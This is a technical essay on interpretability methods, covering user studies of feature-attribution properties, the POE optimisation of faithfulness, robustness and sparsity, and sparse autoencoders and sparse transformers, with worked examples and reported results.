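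Taken literally, the constraint would make every sparse explanation empty, since only an empty explanation has no nonzero scores. In practice, the sparse explanations had two nonzero scores, and the robust ones had the same scores for every input. The researchers had no general optimiser. Because they wrote the three models themselves, they could often use a model's true weights as the explanation. Otherwise they fitted a line near the input, kept the two largest scores of a faithful explanation, or drew random scores and kept the best. They report that random sampling was poor at producing explanations with clearly different properties, so the method lacks a good way to handle a model whose formula is unknown.

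### Screening with simulated users

The researchers began with simulated users because testing three tasks, three models and four kinds of explanation (faithful, sparse, robust, and both sparse and robust) on people would have been expensive. Each simulated user was a decision tree with at most two levels of questions. It learned a task from 10 examples with correct answers and was given numbers rounded to one significant figure. In a second version, the tree could use only the two largest scores when adding up the features' effects, to imitate somebody with little time or attention.

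Ten of the 18 combinations of task, model and simulated user showed differences between explanations, and the researchers tested four of these combinations with people. They recruited 287 participants online, and 156 passed the comprehension checks. The participants diagnosed or assessed imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on medical knowledge. Each person saw one kind of explanation, studied 10 examples and answered 30 questions. There were 16 groups, with a median size of 10 people.

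| Task | Best for simulated users | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden features | Faithful | Faithful beat all three others |
| Counterfactual simulation | Robust | Robust clearly beat only sparse; among top scorers it beat all three others |
| Forward simulation | Faithful and sparse, about equal | Faithful clearly beat only sparse-and-robust |
| Forward simulation under time pressure | Sparse | No clear differences overall; sparse apparently beat faithful among top scorers |

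The simulations predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations. Seven held among all participants, and 13 held among the better-scoring half of each group. No prediction was reversed, but this is weak support because many real differences would not show up with only ten people per group. The result for the better-scoring half needs even more caution because it rests on about five people per group. Selecting people by score also narrows the spread within each group, which makes the statistical results look more certain than they are.

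It made sense to look at the top half because participants' results fell into two clusters, one near perfect and one near the 15 out of 30 expected from guessing. The researchers had explained what the scores in the explanations meant but not how to use them, and after the training examples they asked participants to write down their strategies. At most 36 of the 156 participants described a strategy that the researchers classed as a reasonable use of the explanation. Some of the others looked for inputs that "matched" the explanation, and some ignored it and tried to infer rules from the examples. Choosing the right property probably does little for someone who has not worked out how to use the scores.

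### Why auditing and what-if questions differ

In the auditing task, the model often used the forbidden trait only slightly. A sparse explanation kept only the two largest scores, so it could show a zero for a trait the model had used. One participant noticed this and stopped trusting the information. A robust explanation had the same scores for every alien, so people couldn't use it to tell compliant cases from non-compliant ones. People with faithful explanations did better than the simulated users, because they learned to treat any nonzero score for the forbidden trait as a violation, whereas the simulated users' decision trees set the cut-off as high as their examples allowed. I would expect faithful explanations to work best in this task because they display the answer directly, so the experiment mainly confirms that people can read it.

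The what-if result takes some arithmetic to understand. The alien's risk score was a sum over features of

$$5\sin(20x_d) + w_d x_d$$

which combines a fast wave with a straight trend. For core temperature, the trend weight $w_d$ was 20. The slope at any one temperature is $100\cos(20x_d) + 20$, which is negative about 44% of the time even though the long-run trend is upwards. One question lowered the core temperature by 15. The trend then lowers the risk by 300 and the wave can change it by at most 10, so the risk must fall. A score that follows the local slope would point the wrong way from more than four starting temperatures in ten. The robust explanation gave 20 every time.

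These participants needed an explanation that was accurate over a change of 15 units, but the faithfulness loss covered only the input's immediate surroundings. For a change of 0.01, the local slope would have been the better guide. The result may therefore reflect a preference for faithfulness over a wider range, and Nofshin and colleagues describe this model's robust explanations as more "globally" faithful. The result is also harder to interpret because some participants with robust explanations did well by ignoring them and working out the trend from the examples. They may have done so because information that never changed was easy to set aside.

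The setup of the forward-simulation test favoured sparsity. Its model used only one of two features at a time, so a short explanation lost nothing. The researchers lengthened the faithful explanations by replacing their zeros with artificial scores of 0.6 or −0.6. This isolates the effect of length but doesn't show whether people in a hurry would do better with a short explanation that omits real information.

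### Language models as simulated users

A language model could replace the decision tree and handle many more tasks, but it may also use knowledge it already has. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. Half of the test texts were ones the classifier had misclassified, so always giving the true label would score 0.5. Given only the task description and class names, the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Adding explanations changed their predictions little.

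Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" blocks this shortcut but creates another. The researchers tested an empty explanation that only named the class behind each label, and it outscored every other concept-based method they tried. A designer who chose properties by such scores could therefore reward explanations for revealing what the labels stand for. Poché and colleagues recommend using such an empty explanation as a baseline and testing more heavily on the classifier's errors, where knowing the right answer doesn't help. The aliens served a similar purpose in the human study.

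### Putting several properties into one objective

Once the designer has chosen the properties, POE combines them. For a fixed set of inputs, Tadesse and colleagues define these losses:

| Property | Loss |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness, gradient matching | $\sum_n \lVert w_n - \nabla f(x_n)\rVert_2^2$ |
| Faithfulness, function matching | $\sum_n (w_n^\top x_n - f(x_n))^2$ |
| Robustness, average difference | $\sum_{n,n'} S_{nn'}\lVert w_n - w_{n'}\rVert_2^2$ |
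| Robustness, maximum difference | $\sum_n \max_{n'} \lVert w_n - w_{n'}\rVert_2^2$ |
| Smoothness | $\sum_n\sum_{d,d'} \tilde S_{dd'}\,(w_{nd} - w_{nd'})^2$ |
| Complexity | $\sum_n \lVert w_n\rVert_1$ |

Here $w_n$ holds the scores for input $n$, $S_{nn'}$ is the similarity of two inputs, and $\tilde S_{dd'}$ is the similarity of two features, such as neighbouring pixels. (The paper's running text prints the gradient formula for function matching too, apparently by mistake.)

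The two faithfulness losses can require different scores. For $f(x) = x^3$ at $x = 2$, the gradient is 12, but function matching gives 4, because $4 \times 2 = 8 = f(2)$. Users need the 12 if they are asking about a small change in $x$, or the 4 if they are asking how the feature accounts for the whole output. With several features, many combinations of scores add up to the same output, so function matching at a single input doesn't determine the scores, and the choice among them depends on the other losses.

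POE minimises the sum of the chosen losses, each multiplied by its weight $\lambda$. With gradient matching, average robustness and smoothness, every term is a square, so the task is to minimise a quadratic function. This is called a quadratic programme, and standard solvers handle it efficiently. For maximum robustness, the method adds a number $\Delta_n$ for each input, requires every squared difference from that input's explanation to be at most $\Delta_n$, and minimises the sum of these numbers. The L1 term requires solving a series of quadratic programmes.

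### What a robustness weight does to two houses

Take two similar houses at which a price model has gradients of 2 and 0 for floor area. Let their scores be $a$ and $b$, and let $r$ be the weight on robustness relative to faithfulness:

$$\min_{a,b}\; (a-2)^2 + b^2 + r(a-b)^2$$

At the minimum, both slopes are zero, which gives $a - 2 + r(a-b) = 0$ and $b - r(a-b) = 0$. Adding these equations gives $a + b = 2$, and subtracting the second from the first gives

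$$a - b = \frac{2}{1+2r}$$

| $r$ | Scores | Faithfulness loss | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 and 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.25 |
| Towards infinity | Towards 1 and 1 | Towards 2 | Towards 0 |

At $r = 0.5$, the explanations are more stable but wrong for both houses. The second seller would think that a little more floor area raises her predicted price, when in the model it has no effect. As $r$ grows, each further unit of stability also adds more faithfulness loss. The first step in the table removes 3 units of squared difference and adds 0.5 units of faithfulness loss, but removing the last 0.25 units adds another 0.875.

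Whether the shared score of 1 is a bad explanation depends on the question. If the gradient falls steadily from 2 to 0 between the two houses, 1 is the average slope, and it correctly predicts the effect of changing the first house into the second. Likewise, in the what-if task, averaging the slope of the alien risk score over a wide range of temperatures recovers the trend of about 20.

The same calculation extends to $N$ inputs that all count as equally similar. Each score moves towards the average gradient, and its distance from that average shrinks by a factor of $1 + 2N\lambda_R/\lambda_F$, where $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_F$ are the weights on robustness and faithfulness. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, two inputs end up half as far apart, as in the $r = 0.5$ row. With 100 inputs at the same weights, the differences shrink 51-fold, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number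 of inputs. A designer who tunes the weights on a small batch should therefore divide each loss by its number of terms before using those weights on a larger batch.

### How POE compares with other methods

Tadesse and colleagues compared POE with four methods on simple functions of three features, using 100 grid values per feature. They treated all pairs of inputs as equally similar, so these experiments measure how much explanations vary overall rather than how much they change between neighbouring inputs.

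SmoothGrad has a setting, $\delta$, that controls how far around the input it averages gradients. One would expect a larger $\delta$ to give more stable explanations. On the cubic function, where the output is the sum of the features' cubes, it made them less faithful and no more robust. The gradient for one feature is $3x^2$, and averaging it over normally distributed noise gives

$$3x^2 + 3\delta^2$$

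Every score rises by the same amount, so the differences between the inputs' scores don't change. With $\delta = 1$, the scores at $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ become 3 and 15 instead of 0 and 12.

Smoothing can make both losses worse on the exponential function, because averaging multiplies every gradient by $e^{\delta^2/2}$ and so increases the differences between gradients too. For a sine wave the factor is $e^{-\delta^2/2}$, so smoothing brings the explanations closer together. The effect of $\delta$ therefore depends on the shape of the model, which the user is presumably trying to understand. LIME's neighbourhood setting was also an unreliable control in these experiments.

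*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) introduced AGG, which mixes explanations from existing methods. A quadratic programme chooses nonnegative mixing weights that add up to one, with the aim of improving robustness, faithfulness or a weighted combination of the two. On the image classifier VGG16, the mix chosen for robustness changed by 0.424 on average under small changes to the input, against 0.515 for the best single method. The mix chosen for faithfulness changed by 0.644, so the choice of target mattered more than the mixing.

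A mix of explanations is limited by the explanations it combines. On the cubic function, any fixed mix of SmoothGrad explanations adds a constant to every gradient, so it gains no robustness. Tadesse and colleagues report that AGG did worse than POE on this function because its base explanations were poor. However, their formula uses the same mixing weights for all inputs, while Decker and colleagues choose the weights separately for each prediction, which allows more freedom.

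Wang, Huang and colleagues introduced the fourth method, MOFAE, in *Multi-objective Feature Attribution Explanation For Explainable Machine Learning*. It uses an evolutionary algorithm to produce a collection of explanations that balance faithfulness, sensitivity and complexity differently. A short summary of the work, *Feature Attribution Explanation Based on Multi-Objective Evolutionary Learning* (2024), presents this variety as a way to serve different stakeholders. In the POE experiments, the collection left gaps in the range of balances, and a user could not request a particular balance.

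POE did best throughout, but the comparison judged all five methods by the losses that POE minimises. POE finds the exact minimum of the weighted sum of those losses, so no other method could beat it on that sum. The experiments therefore measure how far the others fall short. POE was also fast on low-dimensional inputs, taking less than a hundredth of a second per setting, against 33 seconds for AGG and about 41 for MOFAE. The researchers say that it slows down when it has to solve a quadratic programme, and they list scalability as a limitation.

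None of these experiments measured whether people performed better with the explanations, but one result suggests that users would notice the effect of the weights. On a cubic function, POE explanations at weights of 0.1 and 0.9 had an agreement score of 0.78 on the most important feature, so changing the weight apparently changed the top feature for about a fifth of the inputs.

### Explaining inputs that arrive later

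The quadratic programme needs all the inputs in advance, so POE uses its Gaussian-process form to explain new ones. The designer computes the model's gradients at a set of reference inputs and chooses a kernel, a function that sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. POE then estimates the explanation of a new input from the reference gradients, generally giving the most weight to nearby references. If the two houses above are the only references, a new house exactly halfway between them gets a score of 1.

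Tadesse and colleagues found that the total loss approached that of the fixed-set solution exponentially fast as the number of reference inputs grew, both on their simple functions and on ResNet-50, an image classifier, with up to 1,000 reference images. Placing the references around the new input gave smaller errors than spreading the same number over the whole input space, as long as they covered at least the distance over which the kernel treats inputs as similar. But each new input then needs its own calculation.

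This form handles gradient matching, average robustness and smoothness, but not the L1 penalty, so a seller who later asks for a short list would need a further step to shorten it. Separating robustness from smoothness is useful for images, where people complain that attributions look noisy, because the noise can be variation between similar images or between neighbouring pixels. In the researchers' examples, SmoothGrad reduced only the variation between similar images, while POE has a separate weight for each kind.

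### Choosing the numbers

Losses with equal weights can still have unequal priority, because their units differ. If the model predicts prices in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, every gradient becomes 1,000 times larger. The squared losses grow by a factor of a million and the L1 loss by a factor of a thousand, so complexity counts for a thousandth as much relative to the squared losses. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) uses criteria that all run from 0 to 1, which removes the units. The designer must still choose which explanations mark the two ends of each scale.

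A weighted sum also lets a gain in one property make up for a loss in another. That may suit the seller, who can accept a slightly less faithful explanation if it is much shorter. For the compliance officer, a limit on the error is safer than a weight, because brevity can't make up for hiding the use of gender.

Some trade-offs between properties cannot be reached with any choice of weights. An explanation is Pareto-optimal if no other explanation improves one property without worsening another. A theorem in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) shows that minimising a weighted sum with positive weights always produces a Pareto-optimal solution. However, varying the weights is certain to reach the whole trade-off curve only under a convexity condition, which convex losses such as gradient matching and the L1 sum satisfy but a count of features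 does not. In the earlier example where a price depended on a plot's width and depth, no penalty weight produced the one-feature explanation, although it was Pareto-optimal. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls such solutions unsupported. *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) explains that minimising one loss while limiting the others can reach them, and the constrained formula of Nofshin and colleagues has this form.

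Replacing the count with an L1 penalty does not guarantee a well-behaved curve either. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) plotted the fidelity of several explanation methods against the number of features they used, on five datasets. With few features, the L1-based method either found the most predictive feature or fell to nearly chance level, depending on the regularisation setting. Someone who tried only one weight could easily conclude that short explanations must have low fidelity, when the weight was just badly chosen.

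Other conflicts remain whatever the weights. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated and equally good models rank them differently, no ranking can be at once faithful to a single model, stable, and complete. Averaging over many models gives a stable answer for the duplicate floor-area figures from the agent and the land registry, but it ranks them as tied.

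Since the right balance varies by user, a designer could show people the trade-off curve. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) does this for accuracy and explainability. Its search approximates the available trade-offs instead of returning one explanation for a fixed weighting. With POE, a designer could compute explanations at a dozen weights and look for the point where further gains in robustness start to reduce faithfulness sharply. In the two-house table, that might be $r = 0.5$. But the curve plots losses, and a seller can't tell from a faithfulness loss of 0.5 how likely she is to misjudge her price.

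Task studies show which property should get more weight, but not whether that weight should be 0.6 or 0.9. Tadesse and colleagues cite the auditing result as a reason to put faithfulness above low complexity, and the what-if result as a reason to put robustness above faithfulness. Participants in those experiments saw only extremes, such as scores that never changed between inputs, and never a compromise like 1.5 and 0.5. Simulated users could screen a dozen intermediate weights with little effort, and a study with people could then compare the two or three most promising.

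## Applying sparsity penalties inside neural networks

A seller can tell what each attribution score refers to because somebody chose and named the model's inputs, such as "floor area" and "bathrooms". The parts inside a neural network have no such labels. Each layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next, and a single neuron may be polysemantic, responding to unrelated things such as postcodes, French verbs and the word "garden". Researchers use sparsity penalties to find parts that people can name, so the penalty affects which concepts an explanation can contain as well as its length.

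The approach assumes that a language model represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations. The model has more concepts than neurons, so the directions have to overlap, but only a few concepts are active at a time. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) give the example of the token "Canada", whose activations might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". If the assumption is right, a method that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions might recover the concepts.

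### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose a language model is reading the agent's description of the house, and let $x$ be the activations of one layer at one token. The autoencoder first encodes them:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result $z$ is the code, and each of its entries is the activity of one unit. There are many more units than activations. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 32,768 units on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the code:

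$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the dictionary vector of unit $j$, the direction that the unit adds when it is active. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 \; + \; \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty on the code. The language model stays fixed while the autoencoder trains, and researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should learn. Afterwards, they read the passages on which a unit is most active and give the unit a name such as "sea views".

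To check that the reconstruction keeps the information the language model needs, researchers can feed $\hat{x}$ into the rest of the model in place of $x$ and measure how much its predictions worsen. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) uses this check to derive an upper bound on the original model's expected prediction error. The paper does not address whether people can understand the units, which reconstruction error cannot measure.

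### Escaping the penalty by rescaling

The loss above has a flaw. Suppose two units are active at 4 and 2, and their dictionary vectors have length 1. The L1 sum is 6. The optimiser can halve the code and double the vectors:

$$4d_1 + 2d_2 \; = \; 2\,(2d_1) + 1\,(2d_2)$$

The reconstruction is identical, but the L1 sum is now 3. The encoder can do this for every input by halving its weights and biases. Ten rounds of halving divide the penalty by 1,024, but the token still has two active units. A penalty on the number of active units would stay the same, so the exploit exists only because L1 is used as a substitute for that number.

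The standard remedy is to fix the length of every dictionary vector at 1. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) reset the lengths after each training step. Halving the code then halves the reconstructed part of the activations, so the error rises. Another remedy is to multiply each unit's activity by the length of its vector before adding up the penalty. The penalty for the rescaled version is then $2 \times 2 + 1 \times 2 = 6$, as before.

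### From L1 to budgets and thresholds

Fixing the lengths does not solve two other problems with L1. It shrinks the activity of the units it keeps, as it shrank the house-price scores. It also produces dead units, which never activate. A dead unit adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error does not push the optimiser to reactivate it. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) gives these two problems as the reasons researchers moved away from L1.

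In 2024, researchers introduced several designs that separate the choice of active units from the strength of their activity:

| Design | Which units stay active | What controls the number |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | All with a positive input | The penalty weight |
| TopK | The $k$ largest for each token | $k$ |
| BatchTopK | The $b \times k$ largest across a batch of $b$ tokens | $k$, as an average |
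| JumpReLU | All above a threshold | The weight on a sparsity loss |
| Gated | All that a separate gate switches on | An L1 penalty on the gate |

TopK sets a hard limit on how many units can be active for each token. It needs no L1 penalty, so it causes no shrinkage, but it allows as many active units for a full stop as for a word with many associations. BatchTopK lets this number vary between tokens. A JumpReLU unit with a threshold of 1 outputs zero for an input of 0.9 and 1.1 for an input of 1.1, so it removes weak activity without shrinking strong activity. The gated design calculates whether a unit is active separately from how active it is, and penalises only the first calculation. TopK and similar designs still produce some dead units, and researchers usually add a loss term to revive them.

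### Adding soft penalties back

A TopK budget limits how many units are active but leaves much of the code unconstrained. Suppose $k$ is 2 and the encoder produces activities of 4, 2 and 1.9. TopK sets the third to zero, and the reconstruction error does not push the encoder's original value of 1.9 any lower. A slightly different input could therefore make the third unit active instead of the second.

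Jacquier and colleagues added a penalty on the L1 sum of the unselected activities, which is 1.9 in this example. The penalty pushes each unit to be either clearly active or close to zero. They penalise only units that TopK selected for at least one input in the batch, because penalising the others would create more dead units.

They also tried another penalty, the L1 norm of the activities divided by their L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares). The square of this ratio is roughly the number of units that contribute substantially to the code. For two units with activities of 2 and 2, the squared ratio is exactly 2, while for activities of 4 and 0.1 it is about 1.05. Halving every activity leaves the ratio unchanged, so uniform rescaling doesn't lower the penalty.

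They tested both penalties on the outputs of three image models. Their main measure, monosemanticity, is high when the images that activate a unit resemble one another. Penalising the unselected activities raised the average score in all 18 combinations of image model, dataset and $k$, and never lowered the reconstruction score by more than 0.001. The smallest gain was from 0.586 to 0.594 and the largest from 0.346 to 0.474. The researchers chose each penalty weight by its effect on monosemanticity in validation data, so that score was likely to rise. However, the units also became more specific by a measure the researchers had not tuned for, the share of a unit's activating images that come from its most common class. For one image model this share rose from 24% to 38%. Both measures are formulas, and neither tests whether a person can tell what a unit responds to.

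### Which units appear again in a second training run

A researcher who reports that a unit detects sea views would hope to find it again in a second training run on the same data. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on ten language models from several random starting points. They counted a unit as recurring if its dictionary vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one from another run (1 means the same direction). They also ranked units by importance, measured by how much the language model's prediction error rises when they set the unit to zero.

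In five of the models, the most important units in TopK autoencoders were the least likely to reappear in another run. On average, 43 to 48 of the top 50 had no match, compared with an expected 19 to 27 for 50 units chosen at random.

This happens because a few enormous activations make one direction account for most of the variation in these models. Suppose the autoencoder has to reconstruct a signal of size 10 along that direction. One unit that points exactly along it can do this with an activity of 10. Two units that point 60 degrees to either side can also do it with an activity of 10 each, because each contributes half its activity along the direction and their sideways parts cancel. A pair at 45 degrees needs activities of about 7.1 each. TopK allows any of these solutions that stay within its limit on active units, so each run can settle on a different one. If a researcher then removes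 one unit of a pair, the other's sideways part no longer cancels, which disrupts the language model and makes the removed unit look important.

An L1 penalty does distinguish between them, because the sums are 10, 20 and 14.1. When Delisle and Tan added one to TopK on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the recurrence of the top 50 units rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The number of active units and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction both changed by less than 1%. They also compared designs, with these results for the top 50 units:

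| Language model | TopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10% | 12% | 86% | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% | 75% | 63% | 95% |

The penalty that researchers had abandoned because it shrank activities makes the most important units much more reproducible. The geometric explanation for this is incomplete, though. It predicts that the penalty will replace the partly aligned units with one aligned unit, but on GPT-2 the number of partly aligned units rose from 65 to 1,307 per run. These units also recurred much more often, at 72% instead of 3%.

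Another remedy leaves the sparsity objective unchanged. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the output, which raised recurrence among the top 50 to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Even then, only 44% to 68% of the units in the whole dictionary recurred.

Checking whether a unit recurs across training runs is a useful way to tell if it is an accident of one run. But even a unit that recurs in every run can mislead people if the objective rewards the same mistake each time.

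### Feature absorption

Let concept A be "starts with S" and concept B be the word "short". B never occurs without A. Suppose the language model represents them by directions $a$ and $b$, which have length 1 and are at right angles. When the input is "short", the model's activations are $a + b$.

An autoencoder with a unit for each concept activates both at 1, so the L1 cost is 2. Alternatively, it can replace the "short" unit with a merged unit whose dictionary vector is $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. This vector also has length 1, and the unit needs an activity of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, to reconstruct the input on its own:

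$$1.41 \times \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} = a + b$$

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower L1 penalty, so training encourages the "S" unit to stay inactive whenever the word is "short". The merger also uses one active unit instead of two, so replacing L1 with TopK does not remove the incentive.

The merger works because B always occurs with A. If B also occurred alone, an autoencoder with only the "S" unit and the merged unit would have to rebuild $b$ by subtracting $a$ from the merged direction, which it can't do because codes cannot be negative.

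Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed this with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, an autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered all four. The researchers then made the second concept, present in 5% of inputs, occur only together with the first, present in 25%. The first unit stopped responding whenever the second concept was present, so it missed a fifth of the cases it appeared to detect. Using one unit to represent both concepts when they occur together reduces their average L1 penalty from 0.30 to about 0.27 per input.

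The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2-2B. One unit seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A second unit, which responded to variants of "short", activated instead. Its dictionary vector had only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first unit's, but on "short" it was about five times as active as the first unit usually is, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing the second unit sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. Taking the "starts with S" direction out of the unit before removing it eliminated this effect, so that part of the unit was supplying the first-letter information.

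They counted such cases using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations with labelled examples. They looked for tokens whose first letter the probe detected but the letter's own units did not, and checked whether one other unit was supplying that information. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser autoencoders. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores cases where several units share the absorbed concept or the main unit is only weakly active.

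Someone who names units by reading their strongest examples will not notice this, because every example for the S unit starts with S and "short" is just missing. If the unit were supposed to detect deception, the cases it missed could be the ones that mattered.

### Choosing the wrong number of active units

Absorption can occur even when the number of active units is right, but setting that number too low causes a different error. Researchers usually compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0, here the average number of active units per token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used artificial data with a known correct dictionary to test what this practice suggests, that any fairly low L0 is acceptable and that a smaller error at the same L0 is always better.

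In one test, each input contained 11 of 50 concepts on average, and many concepts tended to occur together or apart. With an L0 of 11, the autoencoder recovered the concepts. With an L0 of 5, it learned mixtures of them, and its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. The usual plot of error against L0 would therefore lead a researcher to reject the correct dictionary.

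Mixing concepts reduces error because a unit can compensate for concepts left out by the limit on active units. If gardens and patios usually occur together and only one unit may be active, a "garden" unit that includes a little of the patio direction will reduce the average error. When concepts rarely occur together, the mixture is negative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" unit that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". They suspect that such mixtures explain some of the disappointing results from turning up a unit to change a model's behaviour, since turning up a mixed unit activates several concepts at once.

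Setting L0 too high also produced mixtures but left many units correct, whereas setting it too low damaged all of them. Lowering L0 to the correct value during training fully repaired the units, but raising it to that value did not.

Nobody knows the correct dictionary for a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring how much the dictionary vectors overlap, because mixtures that share concepts point in similar directions. On artificial data, the average overlap was lowest at the true L0. On a layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and probes limited to a few units performed best near that value. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100. The overlap curve can be nearly flat over a wide range, so the measure is better at ruling out bad L0 values than at finding the best one. A single L0 may also be too low for some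 units and too high for others. The absorption study found the clearest first-letter units at an L0 of roughly 25 to 100, depending on the layer, and cautioned against calling any value optimal.

An L0 of 200 also leaves far too many active units for a person to read at every token. If these results hold, no single sparsity setting can produce both the cleanest units and a readable explanation. A designer could train with the higher L0 and then show the user only the few units that matter most for a decision, though the explanation would be less complete.

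### Whether autoencoders help in practical tasks

Sparse autoencoders have performed poorly at detecting known concepts. In the first-letter experiments, none of the public autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B matched a linear probe. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite two 2025 evaluations, by Wu and colleagues and by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which autoencoders did worse than methods trained on labelled examples. Delisle and Tan cite SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark on which better reconstruction at the same sparsity did not reliably improve concept detection or automated interpretability scores.

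The comparison with probes is somewhat unfair, because a probe needs someone to name the concept and label examples of it. An autoencoder needs neither, so it could still help find concepts that nobody thought to look for. A researcher could use the autoencoder to find a candidate concept, then train a probe to detect it reliably. Missing "short" would matter less here than in a monitor, but a mixed unit could still lead the researcher to a concept that the model doesn't have.

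### Training a model with few connections

An autoencoder describes the activations of a trained model but reveals little about how the model computed them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained language models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections.

"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" uses a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights rather than an L1 penalty. Training starts with a fully connected model and gradually tightens the limit. After every step, the largest weights in each matrix are kept and the rest are set to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The method also keeps about one in four activations at each location in the network.

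The researchers trained the models on Python code. To see whether the models had become easier to understand, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of neurons and connections, that could still perform the task. The search switches parts of the model on or off to minimise the task error plus the size of the circuit. It replaces the activity of each removed part with its average, so the rest of the model receives a typical value instead of zero.

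Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction error. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another records which kind it is. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the string. Removing a circuit's few parts from the full model badly damaged performance on that circuit's task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

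Gao and colleagues acknowledge that "circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability". To check whether they could understand the circuits, they worked through three by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a researcher-day on each. At that rate, the 20 tasks, which a beginner in Python can do, would take one person about a month.

One of the three circuits counts how deeply a list is nested, which determines how many brackets should close it. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model and ordinary models of similar ability all made this mistake. The successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than the circuit's size, because the researchers had not yet seen the failure when they predicted it.

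At a fixed total size, making a model's weights sparser worsens its predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves predictions and shrinks circuits, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers have had difficulty keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and do not expect them to match the most capable models. In an early attempt to apply the method to existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with layers that translate between their activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model then changed the ordinary model's output too.

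### Training a model with few active neurons

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons rather than the connections between them. Each layer of its five-layer model, trained on short children's stories, has a block of 8,192 neurons, and a TopK rule keeps at most eight of them active at each token. Sparsity makes prediction worse here as well, but extra neurons can compensate. Across 35 trained models, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight required a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same prediction error.

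This model can directly test sparse autoencoders because its correct dictionary is known. Each block's output is a sum of at most eight vectors from a list of 8,192, which is the structure a sparse autoencoder assumes. The researchers trained an autoencoder on one block's output, with the same number of units and the same TopK limit. On average, the closest match to each true vector had a cosine similarity of 0.465. A transcoder, a similar network that predicts the block's output from its input, reached 0.709. So reconstructing activations did not recover the parts that the model used, even with the right number of units, and learning the computation between input and output worked better.

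Korznikov and colleagues used an automated interpretability score to measure how understandable the neurons are. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, the language model GPT-4o-mini reads the passages that activate the neuron most and writes a description. It then receives 20 new passages, ten that activate the neuron and ten that do not, and sorts them using only the description. The score is the share it sorts correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

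| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, equal prediction error | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

The comparison at equal width shows that most of the gain comes from limiting activity, not from having more neurons. The result concerns one very small model, and all the models started from the same random seed. Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story.

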